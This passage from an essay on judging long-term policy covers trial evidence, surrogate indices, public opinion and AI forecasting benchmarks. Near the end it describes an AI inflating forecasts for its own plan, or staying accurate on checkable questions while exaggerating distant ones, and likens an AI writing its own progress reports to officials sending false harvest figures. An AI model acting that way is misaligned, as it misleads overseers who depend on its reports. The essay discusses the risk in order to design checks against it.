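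The first two evaluations found that the programme had made no measurable difference. By 1948, 96 of the original 325 helped boys had appeared in court, compared with 92 of the boys who were not helped. By 1956, courts had convicted 107 of the remaining 253 helped boys of a serious crime, compared with 95 of the boys who were not helped.

The criminologist Joan McCord, who had worked on the 1956 study, traced the men again in the late 1970s, thirty years after the programme ended. Those who had received help were more likely than those who had not to have died before 35 and to show signs of alcoholism, mental illness or stress-related disease. They had less prestigious jobs, and if they had committed one crime, they were more likely to have committed another. Yet about two-thirds of them thought the programme had improved their lives, and most remembered their counsellors fondly, according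 to NZ Skeptics, a New Zealand society that examines doubtful claims.

These men were judging in hindsight, but none of them could see the life he would have had without a counsellor. Parents who have lived with a school lottery for twenty years will likewise be unable to see what would have happened without it. Their satisfaction is worth knowing about, but it is weak evidence of the lottery's effects.

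The early figures did not really contradict McCord's. In 1956 the helped boys' conviction rate was about 5 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 8.5 points if one ignores the pairing. That range is compatible with a small benefit, no effect or a harm of up to 13 points. The trial was too small for "no measurable effect" to be taken as "harmless".

McCord later found that much of the harm was among boys the counsellors had sent to summer camp, perhaps because the boys learned bad behaviour from one another. But the counsellors may have sent the boys who were already most at risk.

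Later researchers have doubted that the programme harmed the boys. A 2010 reanalysis that Welsh and colleagues cite found only small differences between the two groups at the outset, but these favoured the unhelped boys on 19 of 20 characteristics. For example, 31% of the helped boys lived with their mother but not their father, compared with 23% of the others. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) followed the men into old age, by which time 446 of the 506 had died. It found no significant difference between the groups in how long the men lived or what they died of. Eighteen of the helped men had died before 40, compared with 14 of the others.

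The 2019 study weakens the claim that the programme shortened lives, but it does not rule out harm. The helped men's estimated death rate was 18% higher, with a margin of error from 2% lower to 41% higher, and the study did not look at crime. After almost eighty years and three different conclusions, all anyone can say with confidence is that the programme did not do the good Cabot expected.

### Children too young to appear in the results

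Between 1994 and 1998, the American housing experiment Moving to Opportunity enrolled 4,604 poor families in five cities and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group received a rent voucher for use in low-poverty neighbourhoods, the second received an ordinary housing voucher, and the third received no voucher.

Official reports after 4–7 years and again after 10–15 years found no large effects on employment or education. Abt Global, a research and consulting firm, notes that many researchers and policymakers were disappointed. The early results disappointed only people who had hoped mainly for higher earnings, because the adults had gained in other ways. *Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families* (Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues, 2013) found that their health was better after 10–15 years, and other studies found that families felt safer and happier.

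*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) changed the conclusion about earnings by linking the families to tax records up to 2012 and grouping the children by age.

| Effect of being offered the low-poverty voucher | Under 13 when the family enrolled | Aged 13–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income as a young adult | +$1,624 | −$967 (could be chance) |

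Only 48% of the younger children's families used the voucher. The children in those families went on to earn about $3,500 a year more than similar young adults without a voucher, a gain of 31%. The younger children were also more likely to go to college.

Researchers could not have detected the earnings gain for children who moved young much earlier. A child who was eight when the family enrolled in 1996 was 20 in 2008, so the first children with adult earnings were mostly those who had moved as teenagers, for whom the disruption may have outweighed the benefit. Chetty and colleagues confirm that the data up to 2008, when not split by age, show no effect on children's economic outcomes. Even with complete data, averaging across ages would have hidden the gain. If the two age groups were equally large, the average effect would be about $330 a year, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

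Researchers who split a trial's results in enough ways will eventually find a group that seems to have benefited. Chetty and colleagues had a better reason than most for their split, because an earlier study of more than five million families who moved had led them to predict larger gains for younger children. They also tested whether chance could explain the pattern across all the subgroups researchers had examined, and found that very unlikely. But their headline estimate, that moving a young child raises lifetime earnings by about $302,000, is another forecast from early results, because it assumes that a gain measured in the mid-twenties will last.

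The school plan has the same problem. By year 8, the committee will know how some apprentices are doing at work, but the first late starters will be only about fifteen. If the committee judges the whole plan by employment then, it will be judging only the apprenticeships.

### Good signs in false reports

China's campaign against sparrows was a national policy with no trial and no comparison group. In 1958 the government set out to eliminate four pests, and Mao Zedong had put sparrows on the list because farmers complained that they ate grain. Biologists objected that sparrows also eat the insects that destroy crops. One of them, Zhu Xi, cited the case of Prussia, where Frederick the Great tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744 but had to import them again after outbreaks of pests. People in China killed about two billion sparrows within two years.

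According to Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin declared in 1960 that crop yields had been growing steadily and that the success of the campaign to kill sparrows was clear. But insects had been spreading since 1959, and harvests were collapsing. The central government collected its statistics from local officials under pressure to meet targets, so its figures were far too high. It expected larger harvests where the sparrows had gone, and it took more grain from those counties as their harvests fell. Mao called off the killing in spring 1960, but the grain quotas did not come down until 1961.

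The famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. To estimate how many of these deaths the campaign against sparrows caused, Frank and colleagues needed to know where sparrows had lived. Nobody had recorded this, so they used climate, soil and modern bird sightings to rate how well each county suited sparrows. They then compared harvests in more and less suitable counties before and after 1958. The harvest figures came from local records that committees of historians published decades later, when there was no longer a target to meet.

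Before the campaign, harvests had followed similar paths in counties more and less suitable for sparrows. Afterwards, each additional standard deviation of suitability was associated with a fall of 5.3% in rice and 8.7% in wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts do less damage, did better in the counties more suitable for sparrows. Frank and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the crop losses during the famine to the killing of sparrows, along with nearly two million deaths, or about 6.5% of all deaths in those years.

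The estimate for deaths is less certain than the one for crops. Deaths rose clearly in 1960, but over the whole period from 1958 to 1961, the link between suitability and deaths is clear only when the researchers compare the more suitable half of counties with the less suitable half. When they use the full range of suitability scores, the link can't be distinguished from noise. Frank and colleagues think the loss of the sparrows would not have killed so many people if the government had lowered its quotas in time.

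Zhu Xi had anticipated the second-order effects, although the economics website VoxDev attributes the catastrophe to a failure to anticipate them. Bare trees and swarming insects were accurate early signs, and they appeared within about a year. The government had both his correct forecast and this evidence, but acted on false reports instead. If an AI system ran the school plan and also wrote the progress reports that the committee used to judge it, the system would be in the same position as the county officials.

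### Predicting a late result from early ones

Doctors testing a cancer operation can estimate its effect on survival without waiting decades. They measure how much it shrinks tumours and combine this with data from other patients on how tumour size relates to survival. Tumour size is then a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later one. Bernard explains that this works well if the operation affects survival only through the tumour. Social programmes usually affect people through several channels, so a single early measurement will miss some of them.

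The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang (2019) proposed a solution in *The Surrogate Index*, which combines many early measurements into one prediction. For the school plan, it would work as follows:

1. Find an older set of records that follows children from primary school to middle age, and fit a model that predicts their earnings from their early test scores, attendance and family background.
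2. Feed the early results of the children in the trial into the model to get each child's predicted earnings.
3. Subtract the average prediction for children who started at the usual age from the average for late starters.

The answer is right only if the later start affects earnings entirely through the early measurements in the model. Suppose that starting late changes reading scores by c, that each unit of reading changes lifetime earnings by b, and that starting late also changes earnings by d through other routes. Then:

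true effect = b × c + d

surrogate estimate = b × c

If starting school a year late raises reading scores by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation is worth 10% in lifetime earnings, the surrogate estimate is a 1% gain. But a child who starts a year late may also finish a year late and lose one of about 45 years of pay, or roughly 2%. The true effect would then be a loss of about 1%, which no test of nine-year-olds would reveal.

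The method also needs an accurate estimate of b. Children of rich parents tend to read better, and they also tend to earn more for reasons other than their reading, so a model that ignores family wealth will overestimate the effect of reading on earnings. The value of b must also be the same in the old records as in the trial. Records from the time of the entrance exam may give the wrong value once a lottery replaces the exam, for the reasons Lucas gave.

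Athey and her colleagues tested the index on an experiment in California in which several counties randomly chose which welfare recipients took part in a programme to help them find work. They found that employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error was also 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the full nine years of data, because the index left out later changes in employment unrelated to the programme.

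This was a favourable case because the researchers were using early employment to predict later employment, and the first year and a half was also part of the nine-year average. Early results can mislead when comparing different programmes. *Evaluating the Differential Effects of Alternative Welfare-to-Work Training Components*, by Joseph Hotz, Imbens and Jacob Klerman (2006), uses the same experiment to compare getting people into jobs quickly with giving them education and training first. Quick placement was ahead in the early years, but education and training did more good in the longer term. An overseer who chose between the two on early employment would have picked the wrong one, because people still in training were not yet working.

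Bernard tested the index on two Colombian trials that paid families to keep their children in school. He set aside one trial's final results, at twelve years, and predicted them with a model fitted to the other trial. When he used all the early measurements, including university enrolment after eight years, every prediction fell within the margin of error of the true result. With only secondary-school records, the predictions were close to zero and missed the one programme that had a lasting effect. That programme had offered students $300 if they went on to higher education, so its effect on university enrolment did not show up in school attendance.

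Bernard concluded that the method worked four or five years ahead but did poorly at around ten. A discussant of his talk pointed out that even the success was modest, because two of the three programmes had almost no long-run effect and always predicting zero would have got those right.

### How error grows over twenty years

To measure the decline more generally, Bernard applied the surrogate index to eight trials in poor and middle-income countries, including deworming in Kenya, psychotherapy in Pakistan and cash grants in Uganda. The trials lasted from 5 to 20 years and included several rounds of surveys, so he could predict the same final result from earlier or later data. For example, he could predict the ten-year effect on income from data at year two and again from data at year six. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* gives the results.

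The predictions were too low by 0.047 standard deviations on average, though this could partly be chance. Human forecasters usually predict too high. After correcting for the bias in the predictions, Bernard measured how the squared error grew with the horizon. When he compared only predictions of the same result, it grew by 0.0009 a year, with a margin of error from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are compatible with no growth. When he compared all the predictions together, it grew by 0.0026 a year, which is also compatible with no growth.

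Bernard prefers the lower rate, because long-range questions may be easier or harder than short-range ones for reasons unrelated to their range. That rate is a good measure of how fast error grows, but it probably understates how large the error is. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.133, which is a squared error of about 0.018. A squared error that started at zero would take about twenty years to reach that size at the lower rate of 0.0009 a year, or seven years at 0.0026, and few of the predictions were made twenty years ahead.

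Bernard then asked how far a decision maker should believe a prediction. If programmes of a certain kind have no effect on average, and their true effects vary around zero with variance V, the best estimate is the predicted effect multiplied by:

V / (V + squared error)

In his trials V was 0.054. The table applies this formula at both rates. The last row goes ten years beyond the data.

| Years ahead | Typical error at 0.0009 a year | Share of prediction to believe | Typical error at 0.0026 a year | Share of prediction to believe |
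|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 92% | 0.11 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 86% | 0.16 | 67% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 75% | 0.23 | 51% |
| 30 | 0.16 | 67% | 0.28 | 41% |

At the higher rate, a committee that predicted a thirty-year gain of 0.2 standard deviations from early trial data should expect an actual gain of about 0.08. In the model of choosing between two plans, the share of a predicted gain that the committee should believe is r², so r would be about 0.64. The committee would then make the right choice about 72% of the time, compared with 56% for a judge with an r of 0.2.

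These figures may make the method look better than it is. Researchers are more likely to return to a trial after twenty years if its early results were good, and Rethink Priorities notes that such trials may be easier to predict than most. The committee would also need records that follow people for thirty years, so its model would describe children who started school in the 1990s. And the method predicts one programme's effect on the people in the trial, whereas the school plan would change the job market for everyone.

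Twenty years of data also cannot show how quickly error grows after that. Bernard calculated how far ahead a prediction would have to look before it should be discounted by 90%. His preferred assumptions gave 561 years, but the result ranged from 68 to more than 13,000 years depending on whether the growth of error speeds up or slows down.

### Whether people know how they will feel about a result

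A forecast can correctly predict what a plan will do without predicting how people will value it. In 2006 Stockholm tried charging drivers to enter or leave the inner city on weekdays. The trial ran from January to July, residents voted narrowly in September to keep the charge, and it became permanent in 2007.

Jonas Eliasson and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy of Congestion Pricing Forecasts*, found that the planners' model had predicted the fall in traffic, the rise in public transport use and the effect on surrounding roads well enough for planners to make the right decisions. The model was considerably more accurate than experts who judged without one, although it did not predict how much queues would shrink. The early results were also a good guide to the later ones. Traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth almost at once, and the reduction was still there five years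 later.

Public opinion moved much further. Eliasson, a transport researcher who helped design the scheme, said in a 2012 talk, *How to Solve Traffic Jams*, that about 70% of residents opposed the charge when it began and about 70% supported it by the time he spoke. A committee that relied on what residents thought beforehand would have rejected a policy that most of them later supported.

People commonly err in affective forecasts, which are predictions of their own future feelings. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert et al., 1998) reported that people overestimate how long bad events will make them unhappy. Young academics, for example, expected being refused a permanent post to hurt for longer than it did. In *Location, Location, Location* (Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert, 2003), students assigned to university halls of residence by lottery expected the hall to affect their happiness much more than it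 did, partly because they focused on the buildings and thought too little about the friends they would have in any of them. Families facing a school lottery may also overestimate how much the result will affect their happiness.

Researchers disagree about the size of this error. Linda Levine and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that much of it comes from the wording of the questions. When people are asked how they will feel after an election defeat, they predict their feelings about the defeat, but later they report how they feel in general. When both questions are about the same feelings, the forecasts look considerably more accurate. Gilbert and Wilson disputed this interpretation.

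Stockholm's residents might have changed their minds because they learned something, such as how much shorter the queues would be, or they might simply have got used to the charge. The difference matters to an overseer because learning makes a verdict better informed, while people can get used to a bad policy as well as a good one. If residents had learned, their beliefs about what the charge does should have changed along with their support for it.

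In a survey described in Eliasson's talk, more than half of the people who had changed their minds believed that they had supported the charge all along. This is only weak evidence against a simple story of learning, because people can learn without remembering it. *Why Experience Changes Attitudes to Congestion Pricing*, by Maria Börjesson, Eliasson and Carl Hamilton (2016), gives more direct evidence from Gothenburg, which introduced a similar charge in 2013. They surveyed residents before and after the charge began. Support rose there too, but the only proposed explanation that fitted the data was a preference for whatever is already in place.

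If that holds for schools, the committee could find 65% support for the lottery in the regions that have it and 65% support for the entrance exam in the others, and learn nothing about which is better. It would do better to ask in each region about something people don't judge against the status quo, such as how often a child dreads going to school, and compare the answers.

### When early results deserve trust

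Early data were most useful when they directly measured the outcome that mattered, such as traffic in Stockholm or employment in California. They were less reliable when the effect depended on a stage of life that nobody had yet reached. The children in Moving to Opportunity were still at school, and the Colombian students had not yet decided about university. The length of the delay matters less than whether people have reached the decisive stage when they are measured. The committee can therefore trust a fall in tutoring bills as a sign of later tutoring bills, but good reading scores at age nine are weak evidence about careers.

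The sparrow campaign failed for a different reason. The early signs were right but were misreported. Because the government believed inflated figures, an independent inspection of a few dozen fields might have helped, but a better model of how sparrows affect harvests would not have. In the Cambridge-Somerville study the reports were honest, but there were too few boys to distinguish a harmless programme from a moderately harmful one.

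These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often early results mislead, because several are famous because theirs did. Suppose early results point the wrong way in 10 of every 100 programmes, and that 80% of those reversals become well known, compared with only 5% of the other programmes. People would then hear of 8 reversals and 4 or 5 confirmations, and might conclude that early results are wrong about two-thirds of the time.

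There is also an opposite bias, towards missing reversals, because most programmes never get a thirty-year follow-up. If McCord had stopped in 1956, the Cambridge-Somerville programme would now be considered ineffective but harmless. Bernard's eight trials are a better guide than the famous cases because he did not choose them for their surprising results, but they too include only programmes that someone thought worth following up.

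## Whether AI forecasts better than people, and how people could tell

If people are poor at predicting the effects of a thirty-year plan and early results may mislead them, the committee might ask an AI for the forecast. By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. There is also good evidence that AI can predict the results of economics trials. Nobody yet knows how accurately it predicts the distant effects of policies.

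### Forecasting events

The best-known test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest are market questions from four public forecasting sites, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Entrants can search for news and combine several models.

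In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, built by Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A test with too few questions would also find no clear difference, even if one existed.

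The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so they did not answer the same questions as the new systems. The Institute has to estimate how they would have done since, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, considers the comparison unfair. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better when they work in teams and revise their views. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. In an earlier test, the forecasts of the model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. When the Financial Times tested an AI system on American interest-rate decisions, the system did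 about as well as the market, and its explanations cited market prices as a main source.

An AI that gets its accuracy by copying markets is still useful where a market exists, but copying would be a serious limitation for the school committee, because nobody is trading on the results of the school plan. Copying can't be the whole explanation for AI's success, though, because many systems also rank above superforecasters on dataset questions, which mostly test skill with figures and base rates.

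Good Judgment's own evidence is thin. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters were 100% sure of an interest-rate cut in September 2025, while the market put the probability in the low 90s (percent) and the AI's forecast was below 90% for a time. The cut came, but the Brier scores for 100% and 92% differ by only 0.006. It would take many such decisions to show that the superforecasters knew more and were not just bolder.

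The forecasting site Metaculus makes a more direct comparison. Its professional forecasters, known as Pros, answer some of the same questions as AI bots during the same months, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that bots cannot copy them. In spring 2026, the two groups shared 99 questions, all about events due by the end of May. One asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared ones could not affect the choice. It then combined those bots' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for ten Pros.

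Metaculus scores are based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, the gap between two teams' scores is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities. The last column of the table uses this formula to express each season's average gap in terms of probability. The average gaps come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

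| Season | Bot team's average score against Pros | Equivalent bot forecast when Pros gave the right answer 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The Pros won again in summer 2026, but their lead of 0.26 points would be ordinary between equally good teams (p = 0.935). Individual Pros did somewhat better than individual bots. Four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Good Judgment's complaint about the frozen baseline does not apply here because the human forecasts were fresh, but they still reach no more than a few months ahead.

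Some forecasters have changed their minds as a result. In 2025, Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus competition, and he judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they were now close to the best human forecasters.

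An AI can be less accurate than professional forecasters and still be more accurate than a school committee. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives a rough scale, based partly on guesswork, on which an average person scores 0, the best AI forecasting system 30 and a professional superforecaster 35. Most committee members would score much nearer to 0 than to 35. On short-range questions such as next year's enrolment, they would probably do well to start from the AI's forecast.

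### Forecasting the effects of policies

Vivalt's study, published in November 2026, is more relevant to choosing between policies because it tests impact forecasts. Economists often register a trial before they know its results, describing the programme and what they will measure. Vivalt gave these descriptions to six AI models and asked how large each effect would be. One question was how much a pricing scheme would change the chance that a shop visitor would buy something. Vivalt then compared the answers with results published in 2026, after the models' training data ended.

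Two AI models drafted and checked the questions without seeing the results. They produced 14,103 questions from 39 papers, but only 5,307 matched a published result. Vivalt removed results that could not be converted to standard deviations and questions that did not match closely enough, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested only on the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May.

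The table shows the average squared error on those 21 papers. The last column excludes the error due to chance variation in the trials and covers only the 19 papers for which this was possible.

| Forecast | Squared error | Squared error without the trials' own noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
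| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

All the models beat both simple rules, though behavioural scientists and experienced forecasters have often failed to do so on other trials. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its forecasts exaggerated the differences between effects only slightly. When two forecasts differed by 0.10, the results differed by about 0.086 on average.

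In the model of choosing between two plans, cutting the error from 0.0323 to 0.0145 corresponds to an r of about 0.74 and a 77% chance of picking the better plan. That chance is probably too high, because part of the AI's skill may be knowing that some outcomes are easier to change than others. For example, a new app will change how long pupils spend on it more than it changes their marks. Knowing this does not help a committee choose between two programmes with the same goal.

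Vivalt also compared Astra with a tougher benchmark, which used a statistical summary of earlier trials to predict the result of another trial. It covered 47 combinations of programme and outcome, such as the effect of cash grants on school enrolment. The benchmark's squared error was 0.095, over four times Astra's, but the effects in those trials were larger and so harder to predict. After an adjustment for effect size, the error was 0.035, and the difference from Astra's could be due to chance (p = 0.116). It is therefore unclear whether Astra predicts better than a good summary of past trials, where one exists.

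The study did not have people forecast the same results, so it does not show that AI beats people at this task. Vivalt relies on AI's success with geopolitical questions and on the fact that decision makers often have no trial to consult. The nearest human figures, from Otis's work on a different set of trials, correspond to an r of about 0.45 for a single expert and 0.9 for the average forecast of thirty experts. The AI might be better than one expert and worse than a large panel, but only testing both on the same trials could settle that.

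The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also good. Vivalt asked the models for ranges that should contain 80% of the results. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75% and 83% of the results, and for GPT-5.1 they contained 65%. Errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider, so a committee could tell which forecasts to treat with more caution. This is an advantage over the people in Bernard and Schoenegger's study, where every group was overconfident.

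#### Whether the models had seen the answers

These results would mean little if the models' training data had covered the trials. Vivalt used only papers released after each model's cut-off date and gave the models no internet access. Researchers often describe their findings before a paper appears, so Vivalt also searched for seminar abstracts, slides and news reports, and excluded any trial whose findings had leaked earlier. Finally, Vivalt prompted the models to list any results from their training data. They listed none for the papers in the sample but some for papers Vivalt had already excluded, which suggests that this check can catch leaks.

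A model might still be influenced by something it does not recognise as a memory, so Vivalt removed the papers that each model had forecast most accurately, up to about half of them. The models still beat the average of the remaining papers. Astra's squared error was 0.025, compared with 0.042 for the average, after the exclusion of some doubtful papers, including a few whose registrations contained results from a small pilot. Leaks are therefore unlikely to explain much of the models' success.

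The choice of trials is a bigger limitation for the school committee. Vivalt used trials with detailed descriptions, and the models tended to do better when the description was longer. The trials were also fairly short, including a three-month experiment on AI help with patent drafting and a two-year one on an AI tutor in schools. A thirty-year national reform has no comparable protocol, and it would change the job market and the behaviour of people outside any trial.

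### What nobody has tested yet

The blogger Scott Alexander talked to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute about these gaps. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, and asks how far that success extends to other kinds of questions.

A conditional forecast says what will happen if something else does, such as how many school-leavers will have jobs in 2035 if the government adopts the lottery. In the Institute's tests in about 2025, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, as if it did not fully understand them. The researchers expected AI to improve gradually and were working on a new test. They thought it was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person.

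Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, as prices in conditional betting markets can. If governments tend to launch a reform in good times, the forecast outcomes can be better with the reform than without it even if the reform has no effect. The Institute's researchers suggested that an AI could avoid this problem by forecasting every combination of the relevant conditions and comparing cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but not for an AI. According to Alexander, at least one company tries something like this, but no study shows how well it works. The method would fail if the AI left out a condition that mattered, such as a budget crisis that only ministers know about.

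Vivalt's results are evidence that AI can forecast causal effects when a trial isolates them. The Institute is testing AI on larger decisions with Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure what that decision caused. The school committee could learn from this whether an AI confuses cause with coincidence, but not whether it can predict how parents will respond to a lottery, since they may respond in ways that no game includes.

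There is almost no evidence on how well AI forecasts over long horizons. Metaculus held its first tournament for AI bots in 2024, so even that tournament's forecasts were only about two years old by late 2026. Testing a current model on past events doesn't help, because its training data includes what happened. Someone could train a model only on texts written before 2000 and ask it about 2025, but far less text is available from that period, so this would test a weaker system than the one the committee wants to use.

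AI systems already make long-range forecasts that nobody can score yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several models estimate the chance of various catastrophes every week. For comparison, it cites human experts' estimates that AI has a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. Such estimates are hard to check even after the date has passed. If there is no catastrophe by 2030, forecasts of 0.3% and 3% will both have Brier scores below 0.001, even though the second put the risk ten times higher.

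### Judging open-ended proposals

Forecasting one number is also different from judging a whole plan. A committee that wants an AI's opinion of the school plan must rely on the AI to decide which effects matter and how they add up. Research proposals raise a similar problem, because their value depends on what researchers will learn and how important it turns out to be.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the researchers were strongly confident that one proposal was better, and estimated that another human expert would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

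With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The gap between 60% and 77% is less likely to be due to chance.

However, the test measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. A model that judged the proposals better than the experts did would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The same problem arises whenever results are unavailable, because people then have to use human judgement as the standard and cannot tell whether an AI's judgement is better than theirs.

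AI does better at the parts of research where quality is easier to recognise. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. An AI might likewise be very good at designing a trial of later school entry but much less reliable at judging whether later school entry is the right policy for the country to try.

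### Why a good record is not enough

Suppose an AI writes the school plan in 2026 and forecasts that it will raise the wages of thirty-year-olds in 2051 by 4%. Nobody can score that forecast until 2051, but the committee has to vote now. By then the developer will have replaced the model many times, so the score will be little help in judging whichever AI is giving advice at that point. The committee can only judge the AI on predictions whose outcomes are already known, and must assume that its skill carries over to the 25-year forecast.

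That skill may not carry over to longer horizons. As the horizon lengthened, Tetlock's experts lost accuracy much faster on borders than on nuclear weapons, so a good one-year record does not determine how accurate a 25-year forecast will be. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the people with the best short-range records disagreed about 2100 as much as everyone else did.

A good forecasting record may not carry over to new subjects either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did over the eighteen months to October 2026. AI forecasters have made the same mistake. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize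 Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. Conversely, Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people who predicted AI's technical progress well did much worse on politics and culture. The school plan depends on both the job market that AI creates and the politics of schools, so no single record would cover it.

The most serious difficulty arises when an AI forecasts the results of its own plan. On ForecastBench, a system does best by being accurate, but an optimistic forecast for its own plan also makes approval more likely. Planners of railways and bridges had the same incentive, and they nearly always underestimated costs. An AI's forecasts could become biased in this way without any intent to mislead. If its training rewards approval and nobody can score its forecasts for 2051, training can make those forecasts more optimistic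 and will never correct them.

Accurate short-range forecasts, however many, cannot rule out that an AI exaggerates the distant benefits of its own plans. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI does this while answering as accurately as it can every question that people can soon check. Such an AI would build up the same record as a fully honest one, so after a thousand excellent forecasts the committee should still put the chance at 10%. The record might even increase the danger, because a committee that admires it will be less inclined to question the figure for 2051.

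The committee can test for a cruder bias by asking the AI to predict the one-year results of pilots of its own proposals and of other people's, without letting it choose which pilots go ahead. If it is consistently more optimistic about its own proposals, the committee can discount its forecasts or use a different forecaster. An AI that is optimistic only about results too distant to check would still pass this test.

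### Partial checks

#### Old trials with unpublished results

Bernard's method of asking people to predict the unpublished long-run results of old trials would also work for AI. It is the only one of these checks that can score forecasts against real long-run effects before the committee has to vote.

There are few such trials, and they attract attention, so leaks are likely. A poor forecaster can also easily look good on a small number of trials. Suppose an overconfident AI gives 80% ranges for seven trials, the number Bernard and Schoenegger used, but each range has only a 60% chance of containing the result. If its errors are independent, it would still have a 42% chance of being right on at least five. A perfectly calibrated AI would have an 85% chance. The committee would need several dozen trials to tell the two apart reliably.

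The test would also be easier than the real task if the AI could see early results, as Bernard's forecasters did. Researchers should therefore also ask it to forecast from the original description of the programme alone, since that is all the committee has before the school plan starts. The test cannot show whether the AI is biased towards its own plans, because the AI did not design the old programmes.

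#### Agreement between models

The committee could also ask several AI systems that had no part in writing the plan whether it beats the present policy. Suppose two of these systems each have an 80% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, that figure stays at 80%.

Current models are far from independent, because developers train them on much of the same text and they may use the same news and market prices. Asking one model twice is of little use. Vivalt found that repeated forecasts by the same model had an average correlation of 97%. Combining different systems helps somewhat more. In Metaculus's spring contest, the best single bot scored 4.5 points worse than the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots were only about 2 points worse. Adding more, weaker bots made the results worse. In the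 summer contest, a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the Pros, although the top ten were almost level with them.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If one model predicts a 4% rise in wages and another a 2% fall, at least one is badly wrong, and the committee can look for the assumption behind the difference. The models might differ on how many parents will turn to private schools, which the committee could investigate in a pilot. To get honest disagreement, the committee should hide from the models who wrote the plan and ask for forecasts of both the plan and the present policy in the same form. Even so, human and AI forecasters have shared mistakes before, and the models could all make the same mistake about how AI itself will change work.

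#### Predictions that come due along the way

The committee could make approval depend on a list of dated predictions. For the school plan, these might include spending on private tutoring after two years, the share of apprentices who have dropped out after four, and the number of firms taking apprentices in each region. If the early predictions fail, the committee can stop or revise the plan before most of its effects arrive.

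*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) does this for its writers' own forecasts in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes AI progress through 2027. It found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures. By July 2026, further data had raised the preliminary estimate to about 75%. An estimate like this is more useful than a pass or fail. If the AI had predicted 20,000 apprentices by year 3 and there were 13,000, the committee could ask for a new forecast that assumed slower growth throughout.

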